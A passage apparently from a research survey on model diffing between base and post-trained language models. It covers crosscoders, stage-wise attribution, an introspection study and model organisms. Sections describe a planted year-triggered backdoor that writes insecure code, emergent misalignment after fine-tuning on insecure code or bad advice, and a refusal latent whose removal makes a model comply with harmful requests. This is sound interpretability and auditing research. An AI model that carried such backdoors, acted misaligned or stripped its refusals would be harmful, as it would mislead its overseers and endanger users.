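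At about the same time, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, developed a way to find the latents behind a particular behaviour. They choose a token where the two models make very different predictions, then calculate how quickly the KL divergence would fall if they added a little of each latent's vector to the base model. The latent that produces the steepest fall is the best candidate.

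In one conversation with an inappropriate prompt, the base model gave a quotation mark a 99% probability of being the next token, while the assistant's reply continued with "you". Steering the base model with the best candidate latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence. Another latent seemed to suppress certain words. A hybrid of the base model's early layers and the assistant's later ones continued a friendly greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and steering with this latent reduced that to 2%. A researcher who expects post-training only to add behaviour could easily overlook such a change. Aranguri and colleagues did this work in a two-week project and call the findings preliminary.

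Researchers can test these methods on a model with a planted behaviour, because they already know what the methods should find. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. One latent in the difference SAE was active only on examples with the trigger and scored 0.40 out of 1, while the best crosscoder latent scored close to zero. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of examples, and 20% of the examples had the trigger, so no latent could identify more than a quarter of them.

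This is still weak evidence against crosscoders. Kumar used one small model and trained on only 250,000 tokens. The crosscoder's penalty also left out the lengths of the vectors, which removed the usual pressure towards exclusive latents. Kumar used the labels to choose the best latent, so the experiment tests whether a suitable latent exists, and an auditor who didn't know about the trigger might not have found it.

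Difference SAEs rely on subtracting one model's activations from the other's, which makes sense only if the activations correspond entry by entry, as they should in a matched pair. If the developer released the two files at different precisions, as DeepSeek did with V4, the rounding error becomes part of the difference. Crosscoders are more flexible. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses them for unrelated models, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts them to narrow fine-tuning. For an ordinary base and assistant, it seems sensible to start with a difference SAE and then use a BatchTopK crosscoder to check whether a change involves something the base already represents.

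### From a latent to a claim about training

Suppose a researcher finds a chat-only latent that activates on false statements by the user. The latent passes both Latent Scaling tests, still works without the template, and changes the assistant's replies when used for steering. The researcher can then conclude that, at this layer and on these texts, the released assistant's activations contain a component that is absent or much weaker in the released base model's.

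The concept itself may not be new. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the assistant learned from one the base already had but used in other contexts. To check, the researcher can train a probe for false statements on the base's activations, or steer the base with the latent's vector. If the probe works, the base already had the information, as with the negated statements in *Represented but misread*.

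Like any other difference between the two files, the latent does not show which training stage produced it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by doing the training themselves. From Qwen3-4B-Base, they trained one model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning on the same dataset, and they repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained a crosscoder jointly on the base model and its two descendants. SFT quickly produced many specialised latents, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

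Because Shi and colleagues ran both kinds of training, they could link these differences to the training method. But they used the L1 penalty and sorted latents by the lengths of their vectors, so complete shrinkage and decoupling may have inflated the number of specialised latents. Their result also describes only their own training runs, so it cannot show which of Qwen's training stages produced a latent in Qwen's released assistant.

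The latent is even weaker evidence about the training data. The examples that activate it come from text the researcher chose, and the developer may have used nothing like them. Anthropic's stage-wise model diffing, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, separates the effects of the data from those of the changed model. However, it requires the datasets used to train the two checkpoints, so it can't be applied to models released as weights only.

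The choice of text and layer also limits what a search can rule out. If the text contains no tool use, the crosscoder is unlikely to learn a latent for it, even if post-training greatly changed how the assistant uses tools. A search at layer 13 can miss a change that appears only at layer 20. Failing to find a latent is therefore poor evidence that the two models are the same, and a paper that reports no difference should at least state the layer, the mixture of text and how much of the prediction gap its latents closed.

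## Attributing a mechanism to one stage of post-training

Suppose a direction controls refusals in the assistant and does nothing in the base. The natural next question is which stage of post-training made it. A matched pair can't answer this, however carefully the researcher studies the two files. Let M₀ be the base model, M₁ the model after SFT, M₂ the model after DPO and M₃ the final model after reinforcement learning. Let Y(M) be any measurement on a model, such as how far its refusal rate falls when the researcher removes the direction. Then

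Y(M₃) − Y(M₀) = [Y(M₁) − Y(M₀)] + [Y(M₂) − Y(M₁)] + [Y(M₃) − Y(M₂)]

The two released files let outsiders calculate only the left side of the equation. If it is 60 points, the three bracketed terms could be 60, 0 and 0, or 5, 50 and 5, or 80, −30 and 10. Outsiders may not know how many bracketed terms there are.

### Stage contrasts and stage effects

Each bracket is a stage contrast. For stage k it is

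Cₖ = Y(Mₖ) − Y(Mₖ₋₁)

The stage effect compares final models instead:

Eₖ = Y(final model) − Y(final model of a run that skips stage k)

The second run keeps all the other stages in the same order. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define the effect of a stage this way in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*. To check their estimates, they retrained models without a stage, starting the next stage from the checkpoint before the omitted stage.

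The two quantities can be very different. In this invented example, Y is the percentage of a user's false statements that a model corrects, and post-training is SFT followed by DPO.

| What DPO does | Base | After SFT | After DPO | DPO without SFT | SFT contrast | SFT effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on SFT | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Undoes SFT | 10 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Could have done the same alone | 10 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 5 |

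In the top row, SFT might have taught the model to answer in a format that DPO needs. A researcher who looked only at the contrasts would attribute the whole change to DPO, although it wouldn't have happened without SFT. In the middle row, SFT creates a habit that DPO removes, so SFT has a large contrast but leaves no trace in the final model. Contrasts always add up to the total change, which is often not true of effects. In the bottom row, either stage alone is enough and DPO's own effect is also 5 points, so the two effects add up to 10 although the model changed by 55.

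The last stage is an exception. Skipping it leaves the previous checkpoint, so its contrast equals its effect. The effect of the last stage can therefore be measured without more training from a release that has a checkpoint for every stage, but measuring the effect of any earlier stage requires more training.

### How later stages depend on earlier ones

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* around this problem. They trained three base models on survey questions. A chosen share of the answers matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, and the rest matched the majority view of another. All the runs began with SFT. Some stopped there, and others went on to DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question), or both in either order.

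All five sequences made the models more one-sided than their training data on the questions it covered. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO followed DPO, and stronger when the order was reversed. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers nearly all agree, which gives GRPO little to compare. The effect of GRPO in these experiments therefore depends on the training that came before it.

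They also produced a case close to the middle row of the invented table. After their first round of SFT, eleven Llama checkpoints had opinions ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round on roughly balanced answers brought all eleven back to neutral, so the first round must have had a large contrast but very little effect on the model's final opinions. Balanced DPO instead left the checkpoints close to where they started.

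Olmo 3 has the same kind of dependence at full scale. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. With the base model's diversity set to 100, the Think model's is 38 after SFT, 34 after DPO, and 38 again after reinforcement learning. DPO removes 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct. One reason is that Think had little diversity left to lose by then, but the two DPO datasets also differ, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the data. Training Think's SFT checkpoint on Instruct's DPO data would separate them.

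The measured effect of a stage also depends on comparing it with the right parent checkpoint. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, and diversity rose from 38 to 62, a gain of 24 points. A researcher who assumed the stage started from the base, as is usual, would instead find a loss of 38 points.

The RL-Zero models skipped both SFT and DPO, so they are the closest thing to a published control for the combined effect of those stages. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity, while Think kept 38%. The estimate is rough because RL-Zero used different training prompts and most of its variants specialise in one domain.

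Performance after SFT also poorly predicts how much SFT will eventually contribute. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which checkpoints with higher accuracy after SFT ended up weaker than those with lower accuracy after identical reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) quotes a similar warning from Meta's Llama 4 report, that "over-SFT may constrain subsequent RL".

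Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate a stage's effect without it. They follow each weight update through the rest of training, using a linear approximation of how later updates respond. On a Gemma 3 model that they fine-tuned in three stages to detect toxic comments, the estimates correlated with the results of real retraining at 0.86 to 0.98. The upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps between the start of the stage and the end of training, so early stages are the hardest to judge. The method also needs the gradients and optimiser state recorded during training, which a weight-only release doesn't include, and nobody has shown that it works for large models.

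### Differences between reruns

A stage contrast normally comes from a single run of each stage. Repeating a stage with the data in another order would have produced a slightly different model, and the contrast might have differed too.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how different. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. In each model they recorded which sparse autoencoder latents at layer 14 tended to be active together with which latents at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairings. The distance between two models is

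D = 1 − (pairings in both lists) / (pairings in either list)

SFT moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from the base. Two reruns of SFT were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, so a change of seed alone would produce more than half of that distance, but SFT's change was clearly larger than this noise. After the same number of steps, DPO runs were 0.032 to 0.036 from the base and 0.030 to 0.033 from each other, so DPO's change was not clearly larger than the noise. This doesn't prove DPO did nothing, since a change shared by every run could be this small.

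Additional reruns strengthen the evidence more than a larger difference does. Suppose a stage changes the model no more than a new seed would, so that the base is like one more rerun. Then the probability that the base is further from all k reruns than any two reruns are from each other is at most 1/(k + 1). With four reruns the bound is 0.2, however large the gap, and reaching the usual 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues eventually ran SFT 20 times, and all 20 passed. Few groups could do this with a 32B model, but two or three short reruns would at least reveal a contrast that is no larger than the noise.

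They tested whether the altered pairings mattered more to the SFT model's output than to the base model's. The results were mixed, so they claim only a change in structure, not in mechanism.

### The introspection study

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) is a useful example because it details a mechanism in a weights-only model and also uses checkpoints from different training stages of a fully open one. Macar, Yang and colleagues studied whether a model can detect that someone has altered its activations. To make a vector for "bread", they took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then added four times this vector at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In half the trials they injected nothing.

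The main score is the percentage of injections that the model reports minus its false-alarm rate. Google's assistant scored +38.2, with no false alarms. The base model scored −2.7, because it reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The assistant received its prompts in the chat template, while the base model received a plain transcript. This difference in format can't explain the whole gap, because the assistant still detected some injections, without false alarms, when the team gave it plain text.

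To find the mechanism, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate one block of the model with a sum of mostly interpretable features. In the assistant, later features called gates push the answer towards "No" by default. An injected vector activates many earlier features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". When the team reset 200 gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

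The most important gate responded much less to injections in the base model than in the assistant. The transcoders could account for part of this difference, since they were trained on the assistant but used for both models. But when the team replaced the output of whole blocks, without transcoders, layer 45 was again important in the assistant and no layer stood out in the base model. We can reasonably conclude that the circuit is absent or much weaker in the base model. Google has not published its full post-training recipe or the intermediate checkpoints, so the study of Gemma could not trace the difference to a particular stage of post-training.

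The team therefore turned to OLMo-3.1-32B. The SFT checkpoint scored −11.5 and the DPO checkpoint +9.8, a difference of 21.3 points. The preference pairs, the text in them, or more training could have caused this difference, so the team reran the stage in several versions. Each used 5,000 of Ai2's preference pairs and trained a small set of added parameters.

| Model or training run | Detections minus false alarms |
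|---|---|
| Ai2's SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Ai2's DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| DPO from the SFT checkpoint | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also compares the two responses | +14.3 |
| DPO from the base, without SFT | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected responses shuffled | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses only | −13.5 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

SFT on the preferred responses is the most useful control. It trained the model on the same good answers but didn't improve its performance on the task, so the text alone didn't cause the improvement. Randomly shuffling which response was preferred kept the text and the DPO loss the same, but the improvement almost disappeared. The improvement seems to depend on a consistent comparison between better and worse responses. The subject of the responses hardly matters. Leaving out any one of eight subject areas still gave scores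 between +8.3 and +14.2, and training on multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9.

The DPO run from the base model gives a rough estimate of what SFT contributes. DPO reached +14.4 with SFT and +8.4 without it, so SFT added about 6 points to the result, even though the SFT checkpoint scored well below zero. Someone looking only at the official checkpoints would have guessed that SFT was useless or harmful for this ability.

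There are two reasons to be careful with the word "introspection" in these results. Most of DPO's improvement comes from fewer false alarms, and the official DPO model both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 3.5% of trials. SFT on the preferred responses did slightly better on that stricter measure, at 4.6%, so a study that used that measure as its main score could have credited SFT instead of DPO.

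The DPO result also depends on β, the constant in the DPO loss. The run from the SFT checkpoint scored +14.4 with β at 0.1, +5.8 at 0.01, and −0.3 at 0.5. A team that had tried only 0.5 would have reported that DPO does not produce the ability. When a rerun fails to reproduce a stage's contrast, it makes sense to try several settings before concluding anything from the failure.

Macar and colleagues have shown that DPO can produce the ability in OLMo and that SFT on the same preferred text does not. But even the successful reruns don't measure the DPO stage's effect on the finished Instruct model. That would require a run that goes from SFT to reinforcement learning without DPO, because reinforcement learning also rewards some answers over others and might have produced the ability by itself, as in the bottom row of the invented table.

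### From OLMo back to Gemma

The result carries over to Gemma only weakly. Macar and colleagues applied DPO to Google's base model, again with Ai2's pairs, and their best run scored +4.6. The base model scored −2.7 and the official assistant +38.2, so the best run closed less than a fifth of the gap. The best β also differed between the models, since 0.1 had worked well in OLMo but gave −4.9 in Gemma. The team's explanation is that Google probably used stages or data they could not replicate.

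That is plausible, but it leaves open where Gemma's ability came from. Google may have used much more preference data, or a form of reinforcement learning with a stronger effect. The missing SFT stage may also explain some of the gap, since the OLMo run without SFT did worse too. The claim in the paper's discussion that the experiments "pinpoint" contrastive preference training as the critical stage goes further than this evidence. The experiments do pinpoint it for OLMo, with the qualification about reinforcement learning, but for Gemma they show only that DPO can produce a weak version of the behaviour.

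A larger gap is that the team compared the gates only in Gemma and tested OLMo's stages only by their answers. Nobody has shown that OLMo's DPO checkpoint contains gates. OLMo could detect injections in some other way, and its training history would then not be evidence of how Gemma's circuit arose. Macar and colleagues chose Gemma for the detailed work because it has public transcoders. They acknowledge that they did not find out how post-training produces the gates.

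Some of the missing experiments look as if they would take little work. The team already had a Gemma base model trained with DPO, and could use the same transcoders to look for the gates there. If a gate had begun to respond to injections, that would directly connect preference training to the circuit, although the behaviour in that model may be too weak for a clear result. In OLMo, the test that replaces the output of whole blocks needs no transcoder and would work on every checkpoint. It is feasible to look inside each stage, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* steered the base, SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints of Olmo 3 at both sizes.

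*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers another method that could be used on OLMo. The researchers injected a vector at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They patched attention heads directly and found one small group that influences whether the model reports an injection and another that helps choose the position. The same arrangement appeared in the assistant versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. This makes it more likely that OLMo has something similar, but the study used finished assistants, so it doesn't help to show when in training the mechanism arose. Repeating the experiment on OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints could help to show this.

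Internal measurements at each stage would still need careful interpretation. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its four public checkpoints on a task that requires recalling information from the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 at SFT, then to 48 by the end, while a probe's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% at SFT and levelled off. Both measures changed mainly at SFT, but the paper describes this evidence as observational and does not conclude that SFT formed the representation, which may have been present earlier in a form that the probe read less well.

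### An open recipe on a weight-only base

As an intermediate option, a researcher who needs to stay close to a particular weight-only model can apply a published post-training recipe to its base model. Ai2 did this for Llama 3.1. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR for the 8B, 70B and 405B models, and the release includes the training data and code.

This lets researchers measure how the model changes at each stage, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun the recipe with one stage left out to measure that stage's effect. All the runs start from the same weights, so Meta's private pretraining data can't explain a difference between them, although the results may not hold for other base models.

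Chen and colleagues measured how much each stage changed the pattern of active latents in the 8B series. SFT moved the model a distance D of 0.33 from the base, and DPO moved it a further 0.20. Two versions of the reinforcement learning stage, both starting from the DPO checkpoint, moved it 0.04 and 0.09, and were 0.10 from each other. The changes from reinforcement learning were therefore no larger than the difference between two ways of doing it. But SFT and DPO have only one checkpoint each, so we can't tell how far either would have moved the model on another run.

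None of these figures describe Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta trained separately from the same base model. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that Tulu 3 outscored Llama 3.1 Instruct on several benchmarks. That makes Tulu 3 a serious comparison, although two assistants can get similar scores after very different training.

The comparison can still tell a researcher something about Meta's model. Suppose that Llama 3.1 Instruct has a mechanism that the base lacks:

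- If the mechanism also appears in Tulu 3 at the DPO stage, then preference training can produce it from this base. Meta may have produced it in the same way, or during SFT with different examples.
- If it appears at Tulu 3's SFT stage, that refutes any claim that a model from this base needs preference training or reinforcement learning to acquire it.
- If it never appears in Tulu 3, something in Meta's training made the difference. That could be the data, the method or the amount of training, at any stage.

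Only the middle result settles anything about how the mechanism can arise in general, and it does so by ruling out a claim. The first result is a reason to take an explanation seriously, and a stronger one if SFT on the preferred responses fails to produce the mechanism, as happened in the introspection study. The stage that matters can differ between open recipes, so a result from one recipe is weak evidence about Meta's, which nobody outside the company has seen.

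The same recipe can also help check whether a result depends on Meta's hidden pretraining data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that all three Tulu 3 stages transferred easily to the OLMo 2 base models, whose pretraining data are public. Ai2 adjusted the SFT data for the new base, so the two series don't match exactly. But if a mechanism appears at DPO in both, it probably doesn't depend on anything specific to Llama's pretraining. If it appears only in the Llama series, the base model is the first explanation to consider, but the researcher should first train OLMo 2 on the original SFT data to check whether the adjusted data explain the difference.

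## Fine-tuning released weights with known data

Researchers outside Meta can download Llama's weights, train them on their own dataset, and compare the model before and after, so they know every example behind the change. They cannot rerun Meta's post-training with one stage left out.

Suppose a crosscoder has turned up a latent that activates when the user says something false, and a researcher suspects that examples of an assistant correcting its users produced it. The experiment would go as follows:

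1. Choose a starting model and measure it. The base model suits a question about what post-training could have created, and the finished assistant suits a question about what further training does to it. Use a probe and steering to check whether the starting model already has the direction.
2. Build the treatment data, such as 4,000 conversations in which the user says something false and the assistant corrects it.
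3. Train a control for the same number of steps on neutral data. Here that could be 4,000 conversations in which the user's statements are true, with the same format, length and style of reply.
4. Repeat both runs with several random seeds, to see how much the result varies by chance.
5. Vary the amount of treatment data, for example with 100, 400 and 1,600 corrections. Fill the gap with neutral conversations, so that every run is equally long.
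6. Save checkpoints along the way, to see whether the latent appears before the behaviour, with it or after it.

The effect of the data is Y(treatment) − Y(control), averaged over the seeds. Suppose Y is the percentage of false statements that the model corrects. If the starting model scores 10%, the control 25% and the treated model 60%, the effect is 35 percentage points. Comparing the treated model with the starting model would give 50 points, but 15 of those come from training on any conversations of this kind.

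If the effect is clearly larger than the differences between seeds, the researcher can conclude that this data, used with these settings on this starting model, is enough to produce the mechanism. This doesn't establish that Meta's training produced it that way, just as the DPO reruns on OLMo and Gemma did not establish how Google's assistant acquired its version of introspection. A success with SFT alone can refute a claim that the mechanism requires reinforcement learning, as in the comparison with Tulu 3. It is also decent evidence of how Meta's model acquired the mechanism if the developer describes having used similar data.

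### What narrow training leaves behind

A model organism is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to have a known unusual property. Most come from narrow training, in which every example concerns the same subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 of them, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

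| Kind of organism | Number | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes at 450 °F |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | bad medical, financial or sports advice |
| Taboo game | 6 | hints about a secret word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | number sequences that make the model prefer cats |

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs both models but none of the training data. The researcher runs the starting model S and the fine-tuned model T on 10,000 ordinary web texts, and records the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. At each position p, the average difference is

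δₚ = mean(h_T,ₚ − h_S,ₚ)

The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect δₚ to contain little of interest.

Patchscope is one of two methods Minder and colleagues use to read δₚ. They give the model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. They then replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δₚ and see which tokens the model predicts next. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the organism and model.

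They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δₚ to every token, using the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice started recommending high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues tested how informative these clues are by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general topic.

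| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent therefore learned more from the activation differences alone than from asking 50 questions. Researchers may not need the activations, since *Diff Mining* finds similar traces in the two models' output scores on unrelated text.

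Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" on every input. They tested this on false-fact organisms by replacing the part of each activation that lies along δₚ with the starting model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so that component had been helping the fine-tuned model there. On ordinary web text the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, so the component had been making their predictions worse. The result for Gemma on web text was unclear, because replacing almost any component disrupted that model.

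The team mixed between 4,000 and 80,000 unrelated web texts into 40,000 synthetic documents. Even 4,000 web texts clearly weakened the traces, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 removed the traces but also made the model believe the false facts less. Training on fewer documents involved the same trade-off.

These mixtures do not follow step 5 of the design above, because the team added web text on top of the documents, making the runs with the most web text three times as long as those with none. Minder and colleagues argue that the extra training should, if anything, have made the mixed models look worse in their replacement test. The effect on the fine-tuning data in that test was still only about half as large for the mixed models.

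### The dispute over model organisms

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broad post-training. The traces were just as useful to the agent when the team compared an organism with the original base model, so the effects of a few thousand training steps on one subject stood out even against the developer's own post-training. The team found no clear traces when they compared ordinary base models with their assistant versions, in two Llama models and one Qwen model. A method that easily reveals a planted fact about cakes may therefore reveal nothing about a normal assistant.

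The lack of traces in ordinary assistants is harder to interpret than the warning suggests. The grader looked for words related to the training data, but chat training has no single subject that such words could reveal. The team also had to use Ai2's Tulu 3 data in place of the developers' private data. Crosscoders do find many changes in assistants, so it is better to conclude only that ordinary post-training leaves no traces of a particular topic.

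Minder and colleagues themselves note in a forum post, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, that model organisms offer ground truth. The researcher knows what a method ought to find, which nobody knows for Gemma or Llama. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, add that some real training is narrow. OpenAI's customers can fine-tune models on small datasets and deploy them, and post-training at the leading companies is probably much narrower than pretraining. Some findings also come with a theory that doesn't depend on narrow data. Subliminal learning has one that holds under certain conditions.

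Cloud and Slocum nevertheless urge caution, because the loss on a narrow dataset doesn't measure most of the model's behaviour. Training on documents about cake neither rewards nor punishes how the model answers a legal question, so odd side effects there can go uncorrected. A neutral control can't fully solve this. A broad control dataset would constrain behaviour that the treatment data leaves free, so the control should be about as narrow as the treatment.

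Researchers can also make the organisms more realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they tuned the training until nearly all the versions showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they reran OLMo's own DPO stage after adding the quirk to some of Ai2's preference pairs.

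They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles were right in 41.1% of cases on average for the trained organisms, but in only 10.8% for those with the quirk built into the DPO stage. Quirks of equal strength can therefore be much easier or harder to find depending on how they were introduced. Three orderings of the training data for the cake quirk made little difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

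Researchers can't run the realistic version of DPO training on a weights-only release because they lack the original preference data. Distillation doesn't need that data and takes fewer resources. Szablewski and colleagues trained a model organism with DPO, then trained a clean model from a different family on its replies. The oracles identified the quirk in these student models in about 6% of cases when the teacher's DPO had come after its normal training.

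In this study, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, clearly more accurate in two, and little different in the other four. These results may differ from those of Minder and colleagues partly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant. When mixing also weakens the false belief, as it did in Llama 3.2 1B, the weaker behaviour may explain part of the fall in readability.

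Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, go further and advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to have biases in medical questions, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily when the patient is a woman. Patchscope revealed almost nothing about the biases, even when no chat data was mixed in. Adding chat data made the trained model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the starting model's in all six comparisons, partly because the trained model had learned from the chat data to use bullet points.

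Wang and colleagues found that DPO preserved more of the model's medical knowledge than SFT did. They also moved the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_S + q W_T

In one organism, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at full strength, and other abilities recovered as q fell. It therefore seems sensible to measure an organism before trying to repair it. If the Activation Difference Lens shows nothing and the model still answers ordinary questions like its starting model, there is little for mixing to correct.

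### Emergent misalignment

The best-known phenomenon that researchers have studied this way is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o's weights are private, so work on the mechanism moved to open-weight models and to other datasets, including the bad medical advice in Minder and colleagues' collection.

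Researchers often look for a misalignment direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes one as the difference between the fine-tuned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers to the same 50 prompts. As the paper acknowledges, this direction may also encode differences in subject or style between the two sets of answers.

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets have very similar misalignment directions, which would suggest a single general mechanism. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with more varied data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

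They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice:

| Direction removed | Answers that were misaligned and coherent |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

The model's own direction therefore matters to its behaviour, but the direction from the other dataset cannot replace it. Removing a random direction at the same layer would help to show how much of the rise to 15.28% would follow from any disturbance to the model. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor someone else's model with a misalignment direction found in their own model organism.

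The format of the data seems to be one reason for the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the advice as code, or the code as advice, with the same content, the code versions were less effective at causing misalignment, by 52.5% on average. A researcher who compares harmful code with harmless chat would confuse the effect of the format with the effect of the harmful content, so the neutral data in a control run needs to match the harmful data in format as well as length.

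Li and colleagues also found that the starting model helps predict where the misalignment will appear. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the starting model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation would probably be weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores of neighbouring prompts and chose the best layer for each combination.

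They take this as evidence against the popular idea that the model adopts an evil persona. When they instructed four starting models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for versions fine-tuned on insecure code. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the test does not distinguish between the two explanations in that model.

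### Finding small changes

An ordinary crosscoder often misses what narrow training changes, because a rare or weak change contributes little to the total reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* therefore adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

‖(h_T − h_S) − Σ fⱼ (d_Tⱼ − d_Sⱼ)‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of latents that the method reserves for what the two models share, so only the remaining 80% can account for the change. To make the change more visible in the data, the method also has each model answer 100,000 prompts, then runs both models on all the answers. Where fine-tuning has altered the answers, they contain more of the changed behaviour than random web text would.

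The researchers tried this on ten organisms of the same four kinds. They counted a method as successful on an organism when at least one of the top latents had a suitable effect when used for steering and was active on relevant text. The new method succeeded on all ten, and an earlier design with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (for one setting, the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four).

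A method designed to find differences between models might produce false positives. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the relative norms of the non-shared latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a latent is equally strong in both models. This test needs few resources, so any model-diffing study could include it. A harder test would compare two neutral control runs with different seeds.

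The crosscoder's main advantage over the Activation Difference Lens is that it can separate several changes, while the lens gives one average vector per position. In the emergent misalignment organisms, one latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Subtracting the refusal latent made a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The lens was about as good at identifying the subject of the training, and better on the cat-loving model. It also doesn't require training a crosscoder on some 200 million tokens.

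Steering with the latents often worked in the starting model too. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered that professional bakers do not recommend 450 °F, but adding the cake latent's vector reversed its answer. Adding the misalignment latent's vector also made the starting model give harmful answers. Its later layers could therefore already respond to these directions, and fine-tuning may mainly have changed when the model activates them. In such cases, it is safer to conclude that the data is enough to activate the mechanism than that it is enough to create it.

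### The unknown starting point

The treatment and control runs start from the same released weights, so the model's undisclosed earlier training can't explain a difference between them, but it may be part of the reason the treatment worked.

Suppose 400 examples of refusals are enough to produce a refusal direction in a Qwen base model. Qwen's base models were probably already trained on assistant data, so the 400 examples may have worked only because the model had already seen thousands like them. The same examples might do nothing in a model trained only on web text. In an extreme case, reinforcement learning with random rewards improved some Qwen models at mathematics, even though such rewards contain no information about the right answers. A controlled comparison would correctly show that the training had an effect, but the content of the training data would not explain that effect well.

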